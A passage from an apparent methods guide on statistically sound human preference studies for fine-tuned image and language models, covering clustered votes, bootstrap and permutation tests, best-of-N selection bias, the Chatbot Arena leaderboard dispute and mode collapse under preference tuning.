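Comparing an aligned model with its baseline is closest to the problem that Riley and colleagues studied, since both concern average quality. Their advice may need adjustment for other studies. Their raters were trained professionals, and they warn that the advice may be less suitable for untrained raters. Their data also had at most three ratings per item, so they could not test designs with ten or more. Untrained people who judge images by taste may disagree far more, which would increase the rating component. Greater disagreement would not by itself make repeated ratings better than new pairs,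 because the rating term depends on the total number of judgements. But stronger personal leanings would make it more important to recruit many people.

The number of raters per pair also matters if the study takes a majority vote on each prompt, as Chen and colleagues did. Suppose 55% of people prefer the aligned model's output on every prompt and nobody declares a tie. The aligned model should then win about 55% of prompts with one rater per prompt, 65% with 15 raters and 84% with 101. Because the win rate changes with the number of raters even when the models and people's preferences stay the same, majority-vote win rates from studies with different numbers of raters are not directly comparable.

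Some questions about preferences do require more than one rating per pair. If an aligned model and a baseline tie on average, raters might split evenly on every pair, or they might all prefer the aligned model on half the pairs and the baseline on the rest. The first result would suggest that people's tastes differ, and the second that each model is better at some things. One rating per pair can't distinguish these cases, but two can, because raters would agree on about half the pairs in the first case and on every pair in the second.

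## Testing whether a preference is more than chance

After collecting votes, researchers usually test whether one model's lead could be due to chance. They calculate a p-value, the probability of a lead at least that large if the two models were equally good, and call the lead statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The simplest test treats every vote as an independent coin toss. But votes on the same images or by the same person tend to agree, so this test can make a result look far more certain than it is.

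### Why votes are not independent

Suppose 100 people compare the same two pictures of a lighthouse, and the aligned model's picture happens to have better light. Most of them will vote for it, all for the same reason. If each prompt has m votes, and two votes on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average vote is larger than it would be with independent votes by a factor of

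1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 votes per prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the 100 votes are worth about nine independent ones.

Votes by the same person are also related, because raters tend to favour one model or the other. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how badly this can mislead a test. They collected ratings of computer-written summaries, estimated how much raters and documents varied, and simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. A sound test at the 5% threshold should find a false difference in 5% of these studies. Standard tests found one in about 40% when the same three people rated everything, and in about 8% when there were 60 raters.

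The number of votes is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence a study has. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, includes a comparison in which five raters scored 100 images and 100 matching texts. The paper treats the resulting 1,000 scores as data from 100 pairs and five raters, not as independent observations.

### 6,200 votes on 62 prompts

The human study in *PG-MAP* shows how much the choice of test matters. PG-MAP steers the image generator SDXL while it produces an image. It does not fine-tune the model, but the same statistics apply. The study compared PG-MAP with plain SDXL, SDXL with a tuned guidance setting (which controls how closely the image follows the prompt), and another steering method, Universal Guidance. Each method produced one image for each of 62 prompts, all with seed 123. A hundred raters gave 6,200 judgements.

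The table leaves out ties, as the paper does. The vote-level intervals are calculated from the published vote counts. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from it should contain the true value.

| Opponent | Votes for and against PG-MAP | Win rate | Vote-level p-value | 95% interval, votes independent | 95% interval, prompts resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
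| Plain SDXL | 878 to 580 | 60.2% | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 57.7–62.7% | 55.8–64.5% |
| Tuned guidance | 1,055 to 828 | 56.0% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.8–58.3% | 51.5–60.6% |
| Universal Guidance | 1,198 to 596 | 66.8% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 64.6–69.0% | 62.4–71.2% |

The last column comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data to see how much the result changes. Redrawing whole prompts made the intervals about twice as wide. PG-MAP still beats all three opponents, but its lead over tuned guidance looks much less secure. The wider interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01 rather than two in ten million. According to the paper, the vote-level p-values are only descriptive because the votes cluster by prompt and by rater.

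The wider intervals imply that the 1,883 votes in the tuned-guidance comparison provide about as much information as 460 independent votes. With about 30 votes per prompt, a correlation of roughly 0.1 between votes on the same prompt is enough to explain this reduction.

The bootstrap probably used the share of votes on each prompt, although the paper describes it as using the majority result. The averages match the shares of individual votes, and with only 62 majority results, the intervals would extend about 12 points either side of the average, instead of between 4 and 5.

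The vote-level interval doesn't account for the choice of prompts, random variation in the generated images or the raters' personal leanings. Resampling prompts accounts for the choice of prompts and part of the variation in the images, because each prompt's result depends partly on which images were generated for it. It doesn't account for any general effect of seed 123. If the program used the same starting noise for every prompt and that noise happened to favor PG-MAP, every resampled dataset would contain the same advantage.

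In the paper's automatic test, which used 200 prompts and five seeds, PG-MAP's win rate over plain SDXL averaged 55.6% according to PickScore, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between seeds. Luck specific to each prompt could by itself produce a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points, so the test shows no clear general seed effect, though five seeds are too few to rule one out.

Resampling prompts also keeps the same 100 raters every time, so the interval leaves out variation between raters. With that many raters, the omission is probably minor. If their leanings varied as much as in the previous section's invented example, the lower end of the interval for tuned guidance would fall from 51.5% to about 51%, whereas with five raters it would fall below 50%.

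### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for automatic tests of language models in which several questions belong together. In a human study, the votes on one prompt form such a cluster. If s_ip is vote i on prompt p, s̄ is the average of all n votes, and the sums run over prompts and then over the votes on each prompt, the formula is

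SE² = (1/n²) Σ_p [Σ_i (s_ip − s̄)]²

The inner sum adds up the deviations of one prompt's votes from the overall average. If the votes mostly lie on the same side of the average, the sum is large and so is the standard error. If they scatter at random, the deviations largely cancel and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a test that asks the same math questions in several languages, but only 1.10 on another reading test.

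Votes from the same rater also form a cluster. If each rater votes once on each pair, researchers can add the squared standard errors clustered by prompt and by rater, then subtract the ordinary squared standard error, which would otherwise be counted twice. The result accounts for the variation expected from both new prompts and new raters.

A bootstrap can do the same without a formula. A program randomly draws as many prompts as the study had, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each prompt drawn must bring all its votes with it. The program recalculates the win rate, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* used this method in its human study, with 200 prompts, three votes per prompt and 10,000 repetitions.

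To account for randomness in the choice of raters as well, the program draws both prompts and raters with replacement. It then weights each vote by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. The resulting interval tends to be slightly too wide because this method counts the noise in individual votes more than once.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the formula gives nearly the same answer. It is more useful for complicated measures, such as a ranking of several models. Neither method can measure variation that the data don't contain, so resampling results from a single seed or training run can't show what another would have produced.

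### Sign and permutation tests

Researchers can also reduce the votes on each prompt to one result and test those results. The sign test counts the prompts on which each model led, ignores ties, and calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a count at least as lopsided. It is simple and needs no normal approximation, but it treats a one-vote lead the same as a large one.

A permutation test uses the size of each lead. If the models are equally good, it should not matter which one is labeled "aligned". The test therefore swaps the labels on a random selection of prompts, recalculates the average lead, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled averages that are at least as far from zero as the real average. Card and colleagues do the same with automatic scores of machine translation, swapping the two systems' outputs on random subsets of sentences.

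Suppose a study has ten prompts with 100 votes each, and the aligned model's leads are 40, 30, 30, 20, 20, 10, 10, −10, −10 and −10 percentage points. The aligned model is ahead on seven of the ten prompts, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.34. The permutation test gives a lower p-value, 0.08, because the aligned model's wins are larger on average than its losses. Treating all 1,000 votes as independent would give 0.00004.

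The program must swap the labels on all of a prompt's votes together, because swapping them separately for each vote would treat the votes as independent again. Both tests also don't account for how the results might change with different raters, so they work best when many people share the judging.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the average preference and the main sources of variation together. For side-by-side choices, a suitable version is

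log(π_psr / (1 − π_psr)) = β + u_p + v_ps + w_r

Here π_psr is the probability that rater r prefers the aligned model's output in pair s for prompt p. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when π_psr is 50%. The statistical model treats u, v and w as random draws from normal distributions with mean zero, and estimates how widely each varies.

| Term | Meaning | What it lets the study generalize to | Data needed |
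|---|---|---|---|
| β | The average preference for the aligned model | – | – |
| u_p | How far prompt p favours one model | New prompts of the same kind | Many prompts |
| v_ps | The luck of one pair of samples | New samples for the same prompts | At least two pairs per prompt |
| w_r | How far rater r leans towards one model | New raters from the same population | Many raters who each judge several pairs |

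If a study has only one pair per prompt, a single term replaces u_p and v_ps and accounts for variation across both prompts and samples. A study that uses the same few seeds on every prompt also needs a term for each seed's general effect. Leaving out a term limits the conclusion to the particular prompts, samples or raters in the study.

If β is 0.4, the aligned model wins 60% of votes on an average prompt with an average rater. But if the three random terms together have a standard deviation of 1, its win rate over all prompts and raters is about 58%. Researchers can avoid confusing the two rates by averaging the statistical model's predicted probabilities over prompts and raters and reporting the result.

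Steen and Markert used a related model for ratings from 1 to 7:

logit P(Y ≤ c) = μ_c − (system effect + rater effects + document effects)

The left side is the log-odds that a rating Y is no higher than c, and μ_c is the threshold for that point on the scale. Each rater has one effect for general generosity and others for leaning towards particular systems, and the documents have similar effects. The leaning effects are essential because, with generosity alone, three people's shared taste would still count as evidence about the systems. In a side-by-side choice, generosity cancels out, so w_r captures only the leaning.

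Steen and Markert also suggest a simpler solution, which researchers must plan before collecting ratings. In their study, they divided 100 documents into 20 blocks of five. Three people rated each block, and nobody rated more than one. Averaging each block gives 20 independent results, which researchers can analyze with a simple test. But with only a few blocks, the test has little power.

### Majority votes, ties and rating scales

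Some studies take a majority vote on each prompt before testing. *Alchemist* (2025), which introduces a dataset for fine-tuning image generators, used the majority of three trained raters and then a binomial test, which is equivalent to the sign test here. Taking the majority avoids counting the three votes on a prompt as independent evidence, but it doesn't remove leanings that the same raters bring to every prompt. It also treats a 2–1 vote like a 3–0 vote. Averaging the votes on each prompt preserves that difference and still gives one result per prompt.

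Ties affect the reported win rate more than they affect the test. In one comparison in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), the image generator MOSS-Image had 98 wins, 18 ties and 12 losses. The report counts each tie as half a win, which gives a win rate of 83.6%. Excluding ties would raise the win rate to 89.1%, but the lead would still be 86 votes. The 128 votes covered at most 61 tasks, and the report notes that its confidence intervals do not adjust for votes that share a task or a rater.

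The tie rule can also change how results compare. PG-MAP tied with plain SDXL in 27.1% of judgements, but with Universal Guidance in only 10.3%. Counting ties as half a win lowers PG-MAP's win rate over plain SDXL from 60.2% to about 57%, but lowers its win rate over Universal Guidance only from 66.8% to about 65%. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they see the votes.

Another problem with rating scales is that an average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although raters may not. Suppose half of one model's images score 2 and half score 5, while another model's images all score 4. The second model has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if raters saw the step from 4 to 5 as three times as large as each of the other steps, a 5 would count as 7, and the first model would have the higher average, 4.5 against 4.

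*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of beauty standards in generated images, measured agreement between raters with a statistic that uses only the order of the scores, but compared image generators with analysis of variance, which uses the scores' numerical values. The ordered model of Steen and Markert does not assume that the steps between scores are equal, but it does assume that each effect shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every point on the scale. If the average and the ordered model give different results, the conclusion depends on the size assigned to each step.

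### Studies with few prompts

Most of these methods work best with many prompts. Miller's standard formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many language model tests are too small for this approximation. They simulated thousands of tests with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy, then checked how often the intervals contained that accuracy.

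With 100 independent questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was worse in smaller tests, and neither clustered standard errors nor the bootstrap fixed it. In the extreme case, a model that answers every question correctly gets an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certain.

For simple yes-or-no results, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and never has zero width. A Bayesian interval, calculated by first assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and then updating on the results, worked equally well. For clustered data, they favour a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

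Chen and colleagues reported 11 wins in 15 anime prompts, and whether that result is significant depends on the method used. If the other four prompts were losses, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 51% to 96%, which would make the result significant. The Wilson interval is 48% to 89%, the Bayesian interval is almost the same, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.12, so the result is not significant under any of these three methods.

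The criticism matters less for PG-MAP, because a standard small-sample correction for 62 prompts would widen its bootstrap intervals by only about 3%. A study with five prompts, by contrast, can never reach significance with a two-sided sign test or permutation test. Even if the aligned model wins on all five, the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, however many people vote.

Having few raters causes the same problem. Three people are too few to show how much raters in general differ, so neither a clustered standard error nor a mixed-effects model can be used to generalize reliably to other raters.

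### Several comparisons at once

Each extra test makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. *Alchemist* tested four aspects of image quality separately, each at the 5% threshold. If two models were equally good in every respect and the four tests were independent, at least one test would be significant 18.5% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of four tests would need a p-value below 0.0125. Holm's method gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results rather than the chance of making any false finding. With four tests, it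 compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 2 × 0.05/4 and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones.

Corrections can change a ranking considerably. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction.

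Whether a study needs a correction for multiple comparisons depends on its claim. PG-MAP's plan, fixed before data collection, was to show that people preferred the method to all three opponents. That claim requires three significant results, so testing each at 5% does not raise the risk of a false claim above 5%. A study does need a correction if it would claim success after winning any one of three comparisons.

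### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* found no significant differences between ratings of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, and stated that this finding applies only within the scope of its analysis. The two generators could be equal, or the study could have been too small to detect a difference. Card and colleagues showed that common study designs easily miss small differences.

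To show that two models are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide how large a difference would matter, perhaps a net preference of 5 points in either direction, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, they can conclude at the 5% threshold that any difference is smaller than 5 points. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

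Suppose the aligned model has a net preference of 1 point with a standard error of 2.6, the smallest of the four designs for 1,000 judgements in the previous section. The 90% interval runs from about −3.3 to +5.3 points. The result is not significant, but it doesn't establish equivalence either. The study would need about 2,400 prompts with one judgement each to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the models are equal.

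Developers sometimes need to show only that a fine-tuned model is not noticeably worse than its baseline, for example when they train it to be safer and want its answers to stay as useful. Then only the lower end of the interval has to stay above −5 points.

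## Choosing which outputs the raters see

Researchers can bias a comparison towards one model by choosing which outputs to show. Suppose they generate four images with the aligned model and show the best one beside the baseline's only image. The aligned model could then win 80% of comparisons even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Adding prompts or raters would not correct this, because the selection shifts the expected result.

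Researchers can select outputs in several ways, with different effects:

| Form of selection | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Picking examples for a figure | A paper shows the eight most attractive of 200 images | Readers overrate the model, but the win rate stays the same |
| Discarding failures | A team removes images with garbled lettering | The win rate leaves out the model's worst outputs |
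| Regenerating | A program repeats a request until the answer passes a check | The result hides how many tries the model needs |
| Filtering with a scoring model | A reward model picks the best of 16 answers | The win rate describes the model and the scorer together |
| Choosing a seed | A team tries ten seeds and keeps the most favourable | The win rate includes the luck of that seed |
| Choosing a model version | A developer tests 20 versions and publishes the best score | The published score is partly luck |

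Selection becomes cherry-picking when researchers neither disclose it nor correct for it. An attractive figure is especially weak evidence because a model that succeeds on only one image in 20 has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one success in 100 tries.

### How much the best of N gains

In best-of-N sampling, a person or a scoring model ranks N outputs for the same prompt and keeps the highest. Suppose two models are identical, and researchers compare the best of N outputs from one with a single output from the other. If raters always agree with the selector, the N + 1 outputs are equally likely to be the raters' favourite. The model with N outputs therefore wins with probability

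N / (N + 1)

If the second model gets M tries instead of one, the probability is N/(N + M). Four tries against two give a win rate of 67%, and equal numbers of tries give 50%.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best of N outputs has a win rate of at most N/(N + 1) against a single output from the same model. Ties can keep the rate below that limit. In one of the paper's examples, a model is equally likely to give a better or a worse answer. The best of four is the better answer 15 times in 16, but a single answer often matches it. With ties counted as half a win, the best of four has a win rate of 72%, below the limit of 80%.

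Selecting the best of several outputs raises the quality of what raters see without improving the model. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for image generators, best-of-N returns a better single image but leaves the average image unchanged. If quality is normally distributed, the best of four outputs is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The gain grows slowly after that, and going from 10 outputs to 100 adds slightly less than going from one to four.

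### When raters disagree with the selector

A selector's favourite is often not the raters' favourite. Let ρ be the correlation between the selector's scores and the quality that a rater perceives. If both follow normal curves, the expected gain in quality is ρ times the gain with full agreement. The table compares full agreement with a correlation of 0.5:

| N | Win rate, full agreement | Gain in standard deviations, full agreement | Win rate, ρ = 0.5 | Gain in standard deviations, ρ = 0.5 |
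|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.56 | 58% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 65% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.54 | 71% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 | 83% | 1.25 |

Even a mediocre selector creates a large bias. If two models are identical and a selector with a correlation of 0.5 chooses the best of four outputs for only one of them, that model has a win rate of 65%. Many published studies report a lower win rate for a real improvement.

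*WebGPT* (2021) describes a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. A reward model picked the best of 64 answers, and raters preferred that answer to a single answer from the same language model 68% of the time. If the raters had always agreed with the reward model, the rate would have been 64/65, or more than 98%. Under the normal model, 68% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between the reward model's scores and the raters' judgments. Some of the disagreement may have come from the raters themselves.

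A scoring model can also make the same mistake repeatedly. *What to Practice and What to Trust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a program that checks where objects are in an image to select training images for another model. When prompts asked for one object "on top of" another, the program accepted images in which the upper object floated in mid-air. A human study that used this program to choose outputs would show raters the same floating objects.

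Researchers can test a selector by comparing its choices with random ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests testing the selection of training data this way, by fine-tuning one model on answers that a reward model selected and another on randomly chosen answers. If the first model does no better, the reward model or the answers available to it provided no useful signal. In a human study, researchers could measure the effect of selection directly by having raters compare selected outputs with random ones from the same model.

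### Discarding failures and trying again

Removing obvious failures can also create a false lead, though it seems less harmful than picking the best outputs. Suppose two equally good models each produce a broken image on 10% of prompts. If researchers replace the aligned model's broken images but keep the baseline's, the aligned model wins on the 10% of prompts where the baseline fails and on half of the rest, for a win rate of 55%.

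Removing failures from both models can hide a real difference. Suppose the two models are equal except that the aligned model sometimes produces broken images, which lower its true win rate to 45%. Dropping the affected prompts raises the measured win rate to 50%.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) shows how much discarding a few outputs can matter. The study compared real propaganda articles with articles by GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each of six topics. The researchers discarded drafts outside a fixed range of lengths and kept the rest. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims.

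| Articles | Readers who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that did not make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, all articles | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 with edited prompts, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

Discarding two of the 18 articles roughly halved GPT-3's deficit relative to the original propaganda, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Choosing the best of three articles then put GPT-3 ahead, although part of that change came from editing the prompts.

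The 52.7% also reflects some luck, because Goldstein and colleagues used the same readers' answers to choose the best article on each topic and to calculate its rate. If 400 people read each article and all three were equally persuasive, the highest of the three measured rates would still be about 2 points too high on average. Testing the chosen articles on a second group of readers would have avoided this bias. Still, the best of three is a realistic measure of what GPT-3 can do for a propagandist who can test articles before publishing them.

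Regenerating until an output passes a check hides failures in a similar way. Suppose one model gives an acceptable answer 95% of the time and another 50% of the time. If each gets up to five tries, the first produces an acceptable answer for almost 100% of prompts and the second for 97%, so they look nearly equal. The difference still shows in the number of tries, because the second model needs about twice as many on average.

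*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of language models that are too quick to endorse what users do, used a program that generated answers to each prompt until one passed a filter, and dropped the prompt after five failures. The paper reports the average number of tries and the number of dropped prompts for each model. Readers need both numbers, because two models with different dropped prompts are no longer tested on the same set of prompts.

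Choosing prompts after seeing the outputs can have the same effect as choosing outputs. Suppose a baseline succeeds half the time on every prompt, and researchers keep only the prompts on which its image failed. If they show raters those same images, the baseline fails on every prompt in the study. Generating new images for the chosen prompts removes this bias. When looking for their model's weaknesses, Wang and colleagues took the further precaution of counting a failure only if it appeared in at least four of six images.

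### From curated samples to random ones

Language model developers were discussing this problem by 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 with impressive texts and acknowledged in a footnote that the team had chosen them by hand and was "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking". It also reported that a good sample took "a few tries" and that about half of the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. Three months later, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and sampling setting, so other researchers could see what the model typically wrote.

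GPT-3's developers tested whether people could tell its news articles from real ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that a program formatted and selected the articles "to prevent human cherry-picking".

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) studied the effect of selection. GPT-2 continued the opening lines of poems by professional poets. For some judges, the researchers picked the best of GPT-2's poems, and for others they drew poems at random. Each judge saw a GPT-2 poem beside a human one and earned money for identifying which was which. Judges could reliably detect the GPT-2 poems only when they were drawn at random.

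This contrast can make the effect of selection look larger than it was, because one group can score significantly above chance and another not, even when their scores are close. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a later study of Czech poetry, says the differences that Köbis and Mossink found in quality ratings and detection were small.

*Creating a digital poet* (2026) gives a simple example of random selection. After a poetry workshop with a language model, the researchers had it write 30 poems from a plain request. Fifty readers each saw three of these poems and three by established poets, all drawn at random. They labelled the model's poems as human 52% of the time and the poets' poems 54% of the time. Because nobody chose the model's best poems, the result describes its typical response to that request.

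### Choosing a seed or a model version

Choosing one favourable seed for a whole study creates less bias than choosing the best output for each prompt, because favourable and unfavourable samples partly cancel out across prompts. With two equally good models, 60 prompts and the sample component of 0.20 from the earlier study-budget example, sampling luck gives the net preference a standard deviation of 5.8 points. If researchers tried ten seeds and kept the one with the largest lead for the aligned model, that lead would average about 9 points. Choosing the best of ten images for each prompt, against one image from the baseline, would produce a lead of 82 points.

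Some seeds work better than others across many prompts. Researchers can use these seeds fairly if they choose them using prompts outside the evaluation and give both models an equal chance to benefit, since the best seeds for the baseline may not be the best for the aligned model.

Testing several versions of a model creates the same problem, and fine-tuning usually produces many versions, with different settings or amounts of training. Suppose a developer tests five equally good versions in separate studies, each with a standard error of 8 points in net preference. The highest of the five results will be about 9 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if the studies share prompts or baseline outputs, because some of the random error then affects every version equally.

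The developer can still use these results to choose a version, but the published figure should come from a new study of that version alone, with new prompts and seeds.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Selection between model versions caused a public dispute in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by human votes. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts how often one model will beat another from the difference in their scores. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of 64%, and a 10-point lead gives 51.4%. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

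Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from about 2 million comparisons and found that some developers had tested many versions privately and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

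The team tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the site's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. The published intervals support that objection, since the 17-point difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise. But a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit from that noise. The 38-point difference between the two larger versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference in how much users liked them.

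The main disagreement was about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests 20 versions and found that the best one scored about 50 points higher than a single version would. But a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10 versions. LMArena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

These estimates differ mainly because LMArena simulated identical versions, while Singh and colleagues allowed the versions to differ in quality. LMArena's 11 points therefore come entirely from random variation in the votes, but part of Singh and colleagues' 50 points is a real improvement. By the rule for the best of N normal draws, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between their scores, while a gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies about 5.

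LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, draws this distinction and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The argument is reasonable if the developer releases the chosen version, because users then get the better model, but it does not answer the complaint about fairness. Singh and colleagues showed in another simulation that a developer with weaker models on average can outrank a stronger rival by testing several versions while the rival tests one. The leaderboard would then rank the released models correctly but mislead readers about which developer usually makes better ones.

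The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were public. The site's policy (LMSYS, March 2024) described private tests of unreleased models. LMArena cited it as proof that nothing was secret, but also promised to update it to "explicitly state" that every developer could test several versions of a model. LMArena later added that sentence to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three. The site did not adopt the first proposal. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If a developer releases a version tested this way, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

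New votes dilute the bias gradually if the old votes still count. An advantage of 11 points from 3,000 votes would fall to about 5.5 after 3,000 new votes and to about 1 after 30,000. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the bias immediately.

### When selection belongs in the study

Best-of-N is a legitimate quantity to measure when users, like the illustrator in the earlier example, pick from several outputs. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the attention-based seed-selection method, note that people who use image generators typically compare several images for one prompt.

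A fair best-of-N comparison gives both models the same N and the same selector. A human selector should not know which model made which outputs. For example, one group could choose the best of four images from each model, and a second group could compare the chosen images. Two identical models would each win half the time, regardless of how well the first group chose.

N should match the number of tries users make, because the model that is better with one try may not be better with ten. N may also have to account for generation time. If the aligned model takes twice as long per image, a user with a fixed amount of time gets half as many tries with it.

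The choice of selector matters too, especially if developers used the same scoring model for training. *WebGPT* used one reward model to fine-tune its model with reinforcement learning and to select answers. Raters slightly preferred the fine-tuned model's answers when it generated only one per question, but the fine-tuning gave little benefit when the reward model chose the best of several. A study's conclusion about the value of that fine-tuning would therefore depend on whether raters saw single or selected answers.

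Some products show all their outputs instead of choosing one. If an app displays four images, a user may care about the best one, their average quality or their variety. Raters could judge each model's whole set of four, as a user would see it.

### Fixing the choice in advance

The simplest protection for a study of typical outputs is to draw one random seed per prompt before generating anything and show raters whatever comes out. Wang and colleagues did something similar in their automatically scored study of image models. They drew each of their eight training seeds before the runs that used it, fixed their main test prompts before scoring any trained models, and reported results for every seed.

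A plan made in advance also makes later changes visible. Wang and colleagues had named one set of training prompts as their main one, but switched to another after seeing results for the first nine sets. They disclosed the switch and checked that, on their main test, every comparison of averages had the same direction with the original set.

A team that draws its seeds early can still try many and record only the best. To rule this out, researchers can publish their plan and then take the seeds from a number nobody could have known when the plan was published, such as a later public lottery result. If a commercial model does not accept seeds, they can commit to using its first response to each request.

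The plan also needs a rule for failed outputs, such as blank images and refusals. Counting them as losses keeps them in the results. If researchers allow retries instead, they should give both models the same number and report how often each model needed one.

Releasing every output, including the rejected ones, lets others check the selection. A study with 60 prompts and ten images per prompt from each of two models only has to store 1,200 images. Another team could draw a new random sample from those images, show it to new raters and see whether they still prefer the aligned model. In a paper's figures, researchers can show the first output for each prompt, or state how many outputs they generated and how they chose the ones shown.

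## How fine-tuning changes the spread of outputs and varies between runs

Preference tuning often makes a model's outputs better on average but more alike. A study that shows raters one output per prompt can detect the improvement but not the loss of variety. That loss can make the baseline the better model for people who generate several outputs and keep one. Fine-tuning is also partly random, so repeating it with the same data and settings can produce a model that scores several points higher or lower.

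### Why preference tuning narrows a model

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable. If the score were all that mattered, the ideal model would always give the top-scoring output for each prompt. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) is named after this outcome, because a Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability at a single point.

Developers usually limit the narrowing with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, give the standard objective, in which training looks for the model p that maximises

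average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far p has moved from the original model p_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal result is

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for output x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

With a weak penalty, the fine-tuned model may almost always produce the kind of output that raters only slightly prefer. Suppose the original model draws half its bears as cartoons and half as photographs, and raters choose the cartoon 52.5% of the time. In the usual kind of reward model, that is a reward difference of 0.1. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, 73% of the new model's bears would be cartoons. With β = 0.02, more than 99% would be.

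Biases in the reward model make the problem worse. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that the popular reward model HPS v2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy images even when people do not rate them highly. Generators trained on such scores may produce only a single style or overexpose every picture.

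Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, point to another cause. An image generator receives its reward only after the last denoising step, so the training algorithm cannot determine which steps contributed to it. For prompts like "a bear washing dishes", cartoons tend to score higher, probably because most such pictures in the original training data are cartoons. After training with DDPO, a common reinforcement learning method for diffusion models, all the sampled images for such prompts were cartoons.

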